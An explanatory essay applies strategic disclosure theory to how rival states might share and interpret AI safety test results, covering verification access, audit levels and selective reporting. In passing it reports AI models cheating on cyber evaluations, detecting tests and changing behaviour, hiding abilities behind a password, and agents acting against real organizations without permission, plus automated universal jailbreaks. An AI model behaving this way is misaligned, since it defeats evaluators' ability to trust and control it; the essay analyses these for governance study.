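# Strategic Disclosure Theory and States' AI Safety Reports

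## States, safety tests and the problem of believing a rival's report

Strategic disclosure theory is the branch of economics concerned with when people reveal private evidence and what others should conclude when they don't. Economists developed it for sellers who know the quality of their goods and companies that know their own accounts. Much the same situation arises between countries over artificial intelligence. Companies and governments test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and faults and keep many of the results private, while other countries, including hostile ones, have good reason to want them. A government with a bad result can publish it, hide it, or publish only the parts that look good. No study appears to have tested the theory on this case directly, so most of what it implies for AI is inferred from formal models, laboratory experiments, and the way companies and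 governments have handled other secrets.

### What a safety test is

An AI safety test is an experiment on an AI model (a trained program) to find out whether the model could or would do serious harm.

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful when nothing restrains it, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice make a weapon. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, describes one such test on a simulated network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every run they completed, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do but very little about what an ordinary customer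 could get out of them.

In an alignment test, testers check whether a model behaves as its developers intended when it has the chance to do otherwise. AISI has checked whether models would sabotage safety research, and in September 2026 it found that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than OpenAI's previous models had. In a safeguard test, testers try to talk or trick a model past its refusals and filters. In February 2026 AISI published an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks that worked against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is an input that gets past a system's defenses across many different requests.

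A single model can do well on one of these and badly on another. It might be highly capable and well behaved but poorly guarded. The economic models reduce all of this to one number, the safety level, which runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A state knows this number only if it has tested. The number is a crude summary of a real system, but it makes it possible to ask exactly which results a state would reveal and which it would withhold.

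### From the company to the government to the rival

The companies that build AI models test them and sometimes invite outside evaluators to test them too. A few governments have their own institutes. Britain set up AISI in 2023 to give governments a scientific understanding of AI risks, and the institute had studied more than 30 "frontier" systems (the most capable of their day) by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

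How safety test results get from a company to a government depends on the country, and often on goodwill. British pre-deployment testing is voluntary. The minister responsible defended that arrangement in 2026 but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The European Union's code of practice requires independent outside assessors under specified conditions, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes. Even so, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), who propose independent audits of AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that developers can strongly influence when an assessment that draws on their private information takes place, what it covers and what anyone publishes about it. The evidence may therefore be filtered before a government decides what to tell others, and the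 government could pass on a misleading report in good faith. Simple disclosure models leave out this filtering and treat the state as one actor.

Governments have no settled way to take the last step, which is sharing safety test results with a rival government. The US and China have proposed a system to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026), but incident alerts differ from test results.

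When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with enough hardware can run and test it, so a rival state does not need a report. AISI tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro this way and found that they did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The problem of believing a rival's report is worst for closed models, unreleased models, and models that a company or an army uses only internally.

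### Why a rival cares

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, say one reason for rivals to cooperate on AI safety is that the harm can cross borders. In July 2026, during a routine cyber evaluation at AISI with internet access deliberately switched on, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI identified no actual harm, but the internet connection would not have confined such agents to British targets.

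The other reason concerns agreements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes it easier for terrorists to obtain weapons of mass destruction if its developers are careless. If only one state takes care over such systems, it still faces the same danger from everyone else's and has also weakened its own AI industry. Each state might prefer that both be careful, but neither wants to be careful alone, so each needs some way of knowing what the other is doing. A safety agreement gives them very little of that knowledge if they cannot believe each other's reports.

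It is less obvious how much checking states will insist on, and there are precedents both ways. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after negotiators had spent decades solving the problem of verification. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. AI seems closer to the chemical case. If states come to see it as central to military power, as Harack and colleagues think they may, they would find the risk of undetected violations hard to tolerate.

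### Checkable evidence and cheap talk

In the theory, the state that reports is the sender, and the state that reads the report and acts on it is the receiver. The receiver might slow its own development in return, strengthen its defenses, or walk away from a deal. Writers on arms control and computer security use the terms "Prover" and "Verifier" instead. These closely match sender and receiver, but a Prover is trying to show that it has kept a rule, while a sender may be under no rule and may choose to say nothing.

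A sender's statement is either verifiable disclosure or cheap talk. Verifiable disclosure is a report that the sender can withhold but cannot fake, because the receiver can check the evidence in it. Cheap talk is a statement that the sender can make without effort or penalty and that nobody can check. It can be true, and even useful where the two sides want similar things, but the receiver can judge it only by the sender's motives.

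Real reports are likely to mix the two. Suppose state A sends state B a report on a new model. Most of it is a test log covering forty network-intrusion tasks, with ten attempts at each. The log includes the exact instructions, the tools and computing time allowed, the scoring program, and a digital fingerprint of the model version. The model succeeded in 24 of the 400 attempts, or 6 per cent. The report ends with the sentence "no other serious problems were found." A then gives B's testers a week with the model.

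B can rerun the tests recorded in the log. If the true success rate is 6 per cent, B's count of successes will fall between roughly 15 and 33 about 95 per cent of the time. A count of 25 would therefore support the log, while a count of 120 would mean that the log is false, B has been testing a different model, or the two sides did not run the same test.

B has no test it can rerun to check the closing sentence. A may have run thirty further tests and passed them all, run none, or run one on biological weapons, disliked the result, and decided that the problem was not "serious". A could have written the same sentence in all three cases. Harack and colleagues describe the general difficulty as an asymmetric burden of proof: a state can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but to show that something does not exist, it may have to hand over a great deal of evidence of many kinds.

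The log can also mislead B. B's rerun shows that the numbers are right, but not why A sent them. If A had five logs and sent the most flattering one, every figure in it would still pass B's check. Disclosure theory addresses this situation, in which the sender cannot lie about the evidence it shows but can choose what to show.

### What makes a result verifiable across a border

That example depended heavily on B's week with the model, and such access is hard to get. The shallowest kind, "black-box" access, lets testers send inputs and read outputs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites studies suggesting that such testing misses risks that deeper access would reveal. Baker and colleagues list several further difficulties for a suspicious foreign government. Querying a public product reveals nothing about systems that the other state runs in secret, and a dishonest operator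 might recognize the test and return doctored answers.

Handing over the weights would settle much of this, but it would also give the rival the model. Confidential computing is one way to avoid that. Special hardware runs an agreed program on data that neither side can see in full. Both states inspect the program beforehand, then A supplies the encrypted model and B the encrypted test. The program releases only a small output, perhaps just "pass" or "fail", with a digital signature to show that the approved program produced it. AISI has piloted confidential evaluations of this kind with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions of the hardware, which matters a good deal if the attacker is a major state. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are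 more hopeful that physical access, such as inspections of data centers, can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet.

Access is of limited use unless tests give consistent results. AISI has found that raising the usual caps on computing time changes how capable a model appears, so two honest laboratories using different caps could disagree. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* says that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behavior accordingly. A developer could also cause this deliberately. Harack and colleagues describe a model that hides its dangerous abilities until someone enters a password, and they are unsure whether even skilled examiners with full access would catch it.

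These problems affect good and bad news unequally. Harack and colleagues stress that a capability test sets only a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep discovering new abilities for months after a release. A model that breaks into the network has shown that it can, but one that fails may be harmless, may have had too little computing time, or may have been holding back. Safety therefore seems harder to prove than danger, which is awkward for the theory, because its simplest version assumes that senders with good results can prove them easily.

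B wants to keep its test questions secret so that A cannot train the model to pass them, but A wants to see them because a test can also be used for spying. Harack and colleagues give the example of a hidden question that checks whether a military model recognizes a particular camouflage pattern. They suggest that examiners from neutral states might get more access than either rival would give the other.

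How much states could rely on such a third party depends on how deeply it is allowed to investigate. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit could catch | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks of black-box access, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Any intentional concealment |
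| 2, moderate | Months, deeper access, staff interviews, a rerun of some company tests | Cherry-picked results, sloppy practice | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years, full access to all models | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous monitoring, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion |

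B's rerun of A's log belongs roughly at the second level, where auditors assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Companies and their auditors can perhaps accept that assumption, but rival states cannot. Brundage and colleagues designed the fourth level with uses such as US-China agreements in mind, and in January 2026 they judged that neither the third nor the fourth level was feasible yet. The lack of technology and of willingness to give auditors access are probably bigger obstacles than money, since they put the cost of the top levels at several million dollars a year, which is small for a government.

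Domestic practice falls well short of this. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators get only black-box access, that public reporting is sparse, and that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators usually have too little technical information and time. AISI does better than most, since it has run tests with the developers' filters switched off, but a rival government is unlikely to get the same access. Most reports that one state could send another today would therefore be only partly verifiable. The receiver might be able to reproduce some figures if it had access, but it would have to take a larger number of statements on trust.

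### Reading a silence

State B must also decide what to infer when A doesn't report a result. Suppose B knows that A tested whether its model could help someone build biological weapons, and that A could prove a good result without giving up anything. Then A's silence suggests that the result was bad, and by an argument economists call unraveling, nearly every sender should end up disclosing. But A may never have run the test, or may be unable to publish the result without exposing a military secret. States with good models would also stay silent in those cases, so B may be unable to distinguish them from a state hiding a bad result. The central question is when B can infer a bad result from A's silence.

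## Why silence should give bad results away

Under ideal conditions, B can always infer a bad result from A's silence. Two economists published versions of this argument. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether a seller with no competitors could profit by hiding its product's quality. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who may omit unflattering facts but not misstate any. Both concluded that the customer ends up knowing everything relevant that the seller knows.

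Grossman illustrates the idea with a box of apples. Customers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the box unlabeled or label it vaguely, but any label has to be true. A customer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a customer who sees "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six.

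If a safety report is vague, B should likewise assume the worst result it allows. If A proves that its model failed at least 90 per cent of a set of network-intrusion tasks, B should assume it failed exactly 90 per cent, since A would have given a higher figure if it had one.

### Five states

Suppose five states have each tested a model. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example scores safety from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) instead of from 0 to 1, with one state at each level. B knows all this but doesn't know which state is at which level. Each state can prove its level without spending or giving up anything, and each wants B to rate its safety as high as possible.

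If all five states keep quiet, B's best estimate for each is the average, 3. The state at level 5 can do better by proving its score. Once it does, the average of the remaining four falls to 2.5, which gives the state at level 4 more reason to disclose.

| Levels still silent | B's estimate of a silent state | Next to disclose | Its gain from disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
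| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody | 0 |

The state at level 3 had no reason to disclose at the start, because B would have guessed its level correctly. It has to disclose only because the safer states have left the silent group. The state at level 1 is indifferent, since B will rate it at 1 whether it publishes or not.

Each state can work through the whole chain in advance and publish immediately, so the states don't have to act in this order. As Grossman stresses, B doesn't need any past experience of them, because it reasons only from their incentives. That makes the argument easier to apply to AI, where rival states have hardly any record of exchanging test results.

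The argument also works with a single sender, if the five levels are five things that might be true of state A. Grossman thought this was the important case. In a competitive market, good sellers will speak up to distinguish themselves from bad ones, but it is more surprising that a monopolist would have to. Few states develop frontier AI, so the single-sender version is probably more relevant.

### Why no silent group can survive

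Real test results don't come in five grades. Let A's safety level x lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and let s be the level that B assigns to a silent state. A will disclose whenever x is above s. The silent states are therefore those at or below s, and if B's estimate is correct it must equal their average:

s = E[x | x ≤ s]

Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives a short proof that no s above 0 can satisfy this equation. No silent state is above s and nearly all are below it, so their average must be less than s. The safer states in any silent group would therefore rather disclose. For example, if all safety levels are equally likely, the average of those below s is s/2. Suppose at first that only states above 0.9 disclose. B then rates a silent state at 0.45, so every state between 0.45 and 0.9 has a reason to disclose. Once they do, B's estimate falls to 0.225, and it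 keeps falling toward zero as more states disclose.

Milgrom's proof uses a different argument, which covers vague statements as well as silence. A can always prove its exact level, so it will never accept an estimate below the truth. B's estimate is therefore never too low, whatever A's level is. But a rational B is right on average, so if none of its estimates is too low, none can be too high either, and every estimate must be exactly right.

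Milgrom has to assume that B acts in its own interest on any evidence it sees, including evidence it didn't expect. Otherwise B might resolve to ignore whatever A reports, in which case A would have no reason to report anything informative and B would lose nothing by ignoring it. The assumption is natural for a shopper, but less so for a hostile government whose officials have decided that everything the other side publishes is propaganda.

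He also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the evidence. Suppose A has a hundred test results and B has time to read forty. In one equilibrium, A shows its forty best, and B assumes that each of the other sixty is no better than the worst one it saw. A's selectivity doesn't mislead B as long as B knows there were a hundred results.

### The conditions

B has to know that A holds a result. This is fairly plausible for a well-known commercial model and a familiar test, but much less so for a model that an army uses in secret. If B is unsure, a state with a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test. B also has to know what to ask about. Grossman notes that a house can have so many possible defects that the buyer doesn't know what to ask the seller, and AI models seem similar. B can draw conclusions from A's silence about biological weapons, but it can't notice silence about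 a fault that nobody in B's government has imagined.

Grossman warns that his result holds only if disclosure is free. Between states this condition is doubtful, especially for dangerous-capability tests, because a log that proves how well a model breaks into networks may also help B assess A's cyber forces. Small costs needn't matter, though. In the five-state example, a cost of 0.4 would leave the chain intact, since even the state at level 2 gains 0.5 by disclosing. Bertomeu argues more generally, in *Truthful Communication Prior to a Sale*, that neither disclosure costs nor doubt about whether the sender is informed is necessary or sufficient to stop unraveling.

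A must also be unable to fake its evidence. Grossman's sellers back their statements with warranties. A buyer can return a diamond if an objective party finds that it weighs less than the seller promised. States have no court to enforce such warranties, so B would have to check the evidence itself, which would require access that rivals rarely give each other.

Even honest evidence may be of the wrong kind. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) works out what senders must be able to prove for full disclosure. When every sender wants to look as safe as possible, each must be able to prove a floor, meaning that its safety is no lower than its true level. Capability tests tend to prove ceilings instead, because a model's success at a dangerous task demonstrates danger, but its failure doesn't demonstrate safety. If A can prove only that it is no safer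 than some level, it has no reason to send the proof, and B learns nothing when no proof arrives. Longer tests and deeper access would help to establish a floor, but the difficulty of proving one looks like one of the most serious obstacles to applying the theory to AI.

The argument assumes that every sender wants B to think it safer. That is likely if B would respond to good results with restraint, although a state with several audiences may want to reassure one and frighten another. In Hagenbach and colleagues' method for analyzing harder cases, an arrow runs from each type of sender to every other type it would like to pass for. B can deter silence if it can attribute the silence to a type that no other type wants to pass for. When all the arrows point toward greater safety, that is the least safe type. If the arrows form a loop, however, there may be no such type.

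Their example of a loop involves a sender with a hidden bias, and it adapts easily to AI. Suppose A has evidence about whether limits on training or limits on release would make AI safer. B will back whichever rule the evidence favors, but A has a private commercial preference for one of them. If A says nothing, B can't tell which rule the missing evidence favors. If B assumed that it favored training limits, a state that wanted those limits could get them by hiding evidence against them, and a state that wanted release limits could exploit the opposite assumption in the same way. Full disclosure is still possible if B has a third response, such as abandoning the talks, but only if A dislikes that even more than the rule it opposes and B finds it no worse than choosing a rule at random.

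Finally, B has to be skeptical and understand the game, and A has to expect this. If B infers nothing from silence, it will assume A's results are average, and A can hide bad results by saying nothing. Governments employ people to be suspicious of rivals, so they probably meet this condition better than ordinary shoppers do. But good evidence must be able to overcome B's suspicion, because A has no reason to supply solid proof if it expects B to dismiss it.

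### When B can only accept or refuse

The chain of inferences also works only if B's response improves a little whenever its estimate does. B can adjust its defenses or its own pace of development in small steps, but signing an agreement is a yes-or-no decision.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) includes a sales example that also applies here. Suppose A's safety level is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and B will sign only if it expects a level of at least 0.75. If A always proved its exact level, it would get the agreement a quarter of the time. Now suppose A sends the same report whenever its level is above 0.5, proving only that. It can't send this report at lower levels, so the average level behind it is 0.75 and B signs. A would gain nothing by proving its exact level at 0.95, because it already has the agreement, and would lose the agreement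 by doing so at 0.6.

A now gets the agreement half the time, and in half of those cases B would have refused if it had known the truth. On average, B is no better off than if it had never signed anything. B could avoid this, because full disclosure is still an equilibrium. If both sides expect B to read "above 0.5" as exactly 0.5, A has to prove at least 0.75. The outcome depends on which reading they expect, which they could settle in advance by agreeing on a standard of proof.

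Giving B a third option allows stranger results. Suppose B will also sign a partial agreement, worth half as much to A, when it expects a level between 0.5 and 0.75. In the equilibrium that is best for A, A issues the same report when its level is between 0.25 and about 0.31 as when it is above about 0.69, and B responds with the full agreement. At levels in between, A gets only the partial agreement, so it does better at 0.3 than at 0.6. It is hard to imagine a real government proving that its model is "either quite dangerous or very safe", so the example is more useful as a warning about how much withholding the theory permits when B has few options.

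### When B uses the result to drive a harder bargain

Good news may also weaken A's bargaining position. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies receivers that set the terms of a deal after reading what the sender discloses. In its leading example, a buyer can prove how much she would pay for something, but the seller will then charge her that amount.

States could face the same problem. A state with a safe model can use it widely, so it may be able to wait longer for the next one. Suppose that A's test results would therefore reveal the longest pause in training it would accept in exchange for an agreement. B wants the pause to be as long as possible and thinks any limit from 0 to 12 months is equally likely. Without further information, B demands six months, which maximizes the length of the pause multiplied by the chance that A agrees. If A would accept up to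 ten months, B would demand all ten once A proved it, so A gets a pause four months shorter by keeping quiet.

Partial disclosure can still help both sides. Suppose A proves that its limit is below six months whenever that is true, and reveals nothing more. B then lowers its demand to three months, and a state with a limit of four or five accepts when it would otherwise have refused. Ali and colleagues prove a much more general result. In settings like this, voluntary disclosure can come arbitrarily close to any division of gains that the two sides could reach if A committed in advance to a rule for what it reveals. Because the possibilities run from silence to full disclosure, B can infer very little from the theory about what A's silence means.

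B could restore the reward for disclosing by committing to terms before it sees the result. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) explores this remedy with an example about war. Country 1 offers to divide a territory, and only country 2 knows whether its own army is strong. Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point, and country 1 could attack there. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer that country 2 rejects, and they fight.

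DiGiovanni and Clifton show that players can avoid such losses if each can reveal its information on the condition that the other has already committed to an agreed outcome. The players they have in mind are computer programs that respond to each other's commitments, which they acknowledge current systems can't do. States might approximate this with a treaty that fixes the consequences of each possible result before anyone reports, but only if B couldn't back out after reading A's report.

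### When both states report

Rivals would probably want both to publish reports and to read each other's. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) analyzes games in which players can reveal certified facts before they compete, and gives conditions under which everyone reveals everything. Hagenbach and colleagues describe one of its examples, in which firms that make identical goods each know their own production costs. A firm that believes a competitor has low costs expects that competitor to produce a lot, so it cuts its own output. Every firm therefore wants its competitors to believe its costs are low, and the same chain of inferences leads all of them to disclose.

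Hagenbach and colleagues extend this to a wide range of games in which all players make public announcements at the same time and then act. Full disclosure is possible whenever no player's arrows form a loop and each player can prove enough about itself. Their result is weaker than Milgrom's because he shows that full disclosure is the only equilibrium of his game, while they show only that it is one equilibrium of theirs. Two states that met all of these conditions might therefore still both stay silent.

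Whether A would want to reveal that its model is safe depends largely on how B would respond. Smith distinguishes two kinds of good news about a company. News specific to the company, such as a cheaper production method, tends to make competitors retreat, so the company is glad to publish it. News about the whole market, such as strong demand, encourages competitors to expand, which gives the company a reason to keep quiet.

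A state may gain or lose by publishing good news about AI safety. If state A has a safety method that nobody else can copy, it may well want to advertise it. But if A discovers that a common way of training AI agents is much safer than people feared, publishing that result may lead state B to drop its own precautions and speed up. If A cared only about slowing B down, it would publish alarming results and withhold reassuring ones, so B should read A's silence as good news about safety.

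| Broken condition | Effect on disclosure |
|---|---|
| B doesn't know whether A holds a result | A state with a bad result can pass for one that has nothing to report |
| Disclosure is costly | States stay silent when the gain from disclosing is smaller than the cost |
| A can fake its evidence | B discounts good reports, including true ones |
| A can prove danger but not safety | Safe states can't set themselves apart, so the chain never starts |
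| Some senders want to look less safe | B may have no worst case to assume, or silence may be good news |
| B takes silence at face value | Bad results hide in the average |
| B dismisses all evidence | A gains nothing by disclosing |
| B can only accept or refuse | States somewhat below B's standard can share a vague report with those above it |
| B sets its terms after reading the report | Good news can cost A its gains, and almost any pattern of disclosure is possible |
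| Both states report, and good news makes the reader less cautious | Each may withhold reassuring results and publish alarming ones |

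## Silence when the rival does not know what was tested

B can't assume the worst about a silent state if it doesn't know whether that state ever ran the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this kind of doubt as one explanation for why many managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price without affecting later earnings. By the unraveling argument they should publish it, but Dye argued that investors can't distinguish a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who doesn't have any. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the idea and concluded that managers would disclose only part of what they know.

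Applying the model to states requires only one new number, the probability p that A has tested and so holds a result. B knows p but doesn't know whether A has tested. If A has no result, it can only stay silent, because it can't prove that it has none. The other conditions for unraveling still hold.

### How harshly B should judge silence

Suppose p is 0.75 and all safety levels from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Out of 100 states, 75 have tested and 25 have not. If every tested state published its result, only the 25 untested ones would be silent, and B would rate them at the average, 0.5. But any tested state with a safety level below 0.5 would then do better by keeping quiet, so full disclosure can't last.

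If all the tested states below 0.5 stayed silent, the silent group's average would fall to 0.35, and those between 0.35 and 0.5 would go back to publishing. In equilibrium, the cutoff is 1/3. The 25 tested states below it stay silent and average 1/6, and the 25 untested states average 1/2, so the silent group as a whole averages 1/3. A state exactly at 1/3 therefore gets the same rating whether it publishes or not.

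The same reasoning gives the disclosure threshold t for any p. Untested states make up a share 1 − p of the total and average 1/2. States hiding a result make up a share pt and average t/2. B rates silence at the average of the two groups, and at the threshold this rating must equal t:

t = [(1 − p)(1/2) + pt(t/2)] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. If q is the square root of 1 − p, the positive solution is

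t = q / (1 + q)

A fraction q of all states are silent, and a fraction 1 − q of those silent states are hiding something.

| Chance that a state has tested (p) | Threshold (also the share of tested states that hide their result) | Share of all states that are silent | Share of silent states that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.96 | 1/6 | 20% | 80% |
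| 0.99 | 1/11 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 1/101 | 1% | 99% |

Hiding declines slowly as testing becomes nearly certain. When p rises from 0.96 to 0.99, the chance that a state hasn't tested falls by three-quarters, but the share of tested states that hide their results falls only from about 17 to 9 per cent. For that share to fall below 1 per cent, B would have to be about 99.99 per cent sure that A had tested. When B's remaining doubt is small, the threshold is close to the square root of that doubt, so the doubt has to fall by a factor of a hundred for hiding to fall by a factor of ten.

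The results that stay hidden are the worst ones. B isn't misled by much, since at p = 0.99 it rates a silent state at only 0.09. But even this small error matters if a level of 0 would lead to a catastrophe and a level of 0.09 to a bad accident.

This leads B to underrate honest states that have no result. At p = 0.99, an untested state is on average as safe as any other, but B rates it at 0.09 instead of 0.5. *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2012) reproduces Jung and Kwon's general equation, which implies that, for any spread of safety levels, the total amount by which B underrates untested states equals the total amount by which it overrates states that are hiding a result. A state that doesn't yet know whether it will have a result therefore can't expect to gain from B's doubt, provided that its payoff rises in proportion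 to its rating.

Smith proves that there is only one threshold and that it is always below the overall average, so a state with an average result publishes it. He also shows that if results follow a bell curve, the chance of disclosure depends on neither the average nor the spread. In that case, B has no reason to expect A to publish more often than another country just because everyone already knows that A's models tend to be safer.

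The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer the probability of testing from the rival's response to silence. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski point out that investors' estimate of how likely a manager was to know something can be inferred from the company's share price after a silence. Similarly, if B treats a silent A as though its safety level were 0.4, B is acting as though A had about a 56 per cent chance of having tested.

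Jung and Kwon observe that managers who have stayed silent may speak up after investors learn bad news from another source, to show that things are not as bad as investors fear. Suppose A is hiding a result of 0.25 while B rates it at 1/3. If outside researchers then find a flaw that lowers B's rating to 0.15, A gains by publishing its result. But the date on the test log may show that A had the result all along, and B can take that into account the next time A is silent.

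### Ten passes and two missing failures

Governments would normally report on many tests at once, which lets them choose what to leave out. *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (Shin, 2006) models a company with several projects, each of which succeeds or fails. When the manager reports, she knows how some of the projects turned out, but investors don't know which outcomes she knows.

Full disclosure is never an equilibrium in this model. If investors believed the manager was showing them everything, she could leave out a failure and they would assume the project was unfinished. Shin focuses on an equilibrium he calls "sanitization", in which the manager shows every success and no failures. More complicated equilibria exist, and Shin describes this one as a caricature, but it captures how people use their discretion to present the best case.

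Now replace the projects with twelve standard safety tests. Suppose a typical model passes each test with probability r = 0.8, and B thinks there is a probability θ = 0.75 that A has run any particular one. A publishes ten passes and doesn't mention the other two tests. Shin's formula gives the chance that the model would pass a missing test:

(r − θr) / (1 − θr)

In this example, B should lower its estimated chance of a pass on each missing test from 80 per cent to 50 per cent. If B were 95 per cent sure that A had run each test, the estimate would be 17 per cent, and if B were certain, it would be zero.

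B can make this adjustment only because it knows that there are twelve tests. If A designs its own tests, B sees ten passes and no sign that any results are missing. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to have run ten tests or twelve, and that A never reports a failure. A model with an 80 per cent chance of passing each test passes ten out of ten about 11 per cent of the time, and exactly ten out of twelve about 28 per cent of the time. On seeing ten passes, B should therefore put the chance that A is hiding two failures at 73 per cent. A state that ran only ten tests, and whose model passed them all, would face the same suspicion.

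A can also edit the data from a single test. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, observes that it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete. In her model, a sender with a lot of data and a bad result drops observations until the rest looks like a better sender's complete data. Suppose A's AI model succeeded at a dangerous task in 100 of 1,000 attempts, and a safer one would have succeeded 2 per cent of the time. A can publish all 900 failures and only 18 of the successes. The published success rate is then about 2 per cent, and every attempt in the log is genuine. A log with no successes might have looked less natural.

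B could catch this trick by rerunning the test, if A gave it the model for long enough, or by knowing that A had made 1,000 attempts, because 82 would be missing. Gao shows that all attempts to mislead fail when the receiver knows how much data the sender has. The less certain the receiver is about the amount, the more the sender can leave out. This helps senders with a lot of data and bad results, while senders with good results but little data are doubted even though they publish everything. A small country that had just begun testing could easily be in the latter group.

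*Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011) shows that B should rate A higher for publishing a single result late than for publishing the same result early. In the paper's model, the sender may learn up to two results over two periods. Suppose A publishes one result in the second year, and B wonders whether it is hiding another. If A had known the other result in the first year, it would have published it then unless it was fairly bad. Anything A has been hiding since then is therefore likely to be worse, but A is also less likely to be hiding anything. Guttman and colleagues prove that the second effect always outweighs the first. They assume that the sender has the same chance of learning a missing result in each period, which may not be true of a government that is rapidly expanding its testing.

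### Further tests that B can't count

A could try to reassure B by announcing one test in advance and publishing the result whatever it is. This prevents A from hiding that result, but A can still run other tests in private. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study this problem with drug companies in mind. Companies register some trials with the American regulator in advance, but they can run more after the drug is approved, and they sometimes conceal or delay bad findings from these later trials despite a legal duty to report them.

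In the model, the sender publicly commits to one experiment, and both sides see the outcome. The sender then learns its capacity, the largest number of further experiments it can run. It can run any number up to that limit and choose which outcomes to publish, and the receiver sees only those.

If B knows A's testing capacity, the possibility of further tests does not harm A. Suppose B knows that A could run at most three more tests. A can run three pointless tests, which would come out the same way for any model, and publish them all. B then knows that A had no capacity left for a hidden test. But if B thinks A might have been able to run four, B can't rule out a hidden fourth test.

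Dai and colleagues illustrate the damage with an example in which the receiver has three possible actions, worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender. Suppose A, the sender, has a model that is either safe or unsafe, and B, the receiver, can choose no agreement, a limited agreement or a full agreement. B refuses any agreement if it thinks the chance that the model is safe is below 1/3, signs the limited one if the chance is between 1/3 and 2/3, and signs the full one if it is above 2/3.

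Suppose B initially thinks there is a 1/4 chance that the model is safe. If A could promise to run no other tests, it would do best with a lenient public test that all safe models and two-thirds of unsafe models pass. A third of the models that pass would then be safe, which is just enough for the limited agreement. A's average payoff would be 1.5, compared with 0.75 if the test always revealed whether the model was safe.

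Now suppose B thinks there is an even chance that A can run a second, perfectly accurate test in private after its model passes the public one. If this test showed that the model was safe, A would publish the proof and get the full agreement. Otherwise it would say nothing and hope to keep the limited one. Of every six models that pass the public test, two are safe and four are unsafe. On average, A could prove that one of the two safe models is safe, and it would say nothing more about the other five, only one of which is safe. If A is silent, B therefore sees a 1/5 chance that the model is safe and refuses to sign. The public test has become useless, even though A ran it honestly and published the result.

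A can recover part of the loss by making the public test stricter. If a pass raises B's estimate to 4/9, the estimate falls only to 1/3 when B allows for what A might be hiding. A's best average payoff is then about 1.31, according to a formula Dai and colleagues derive for cases like this.

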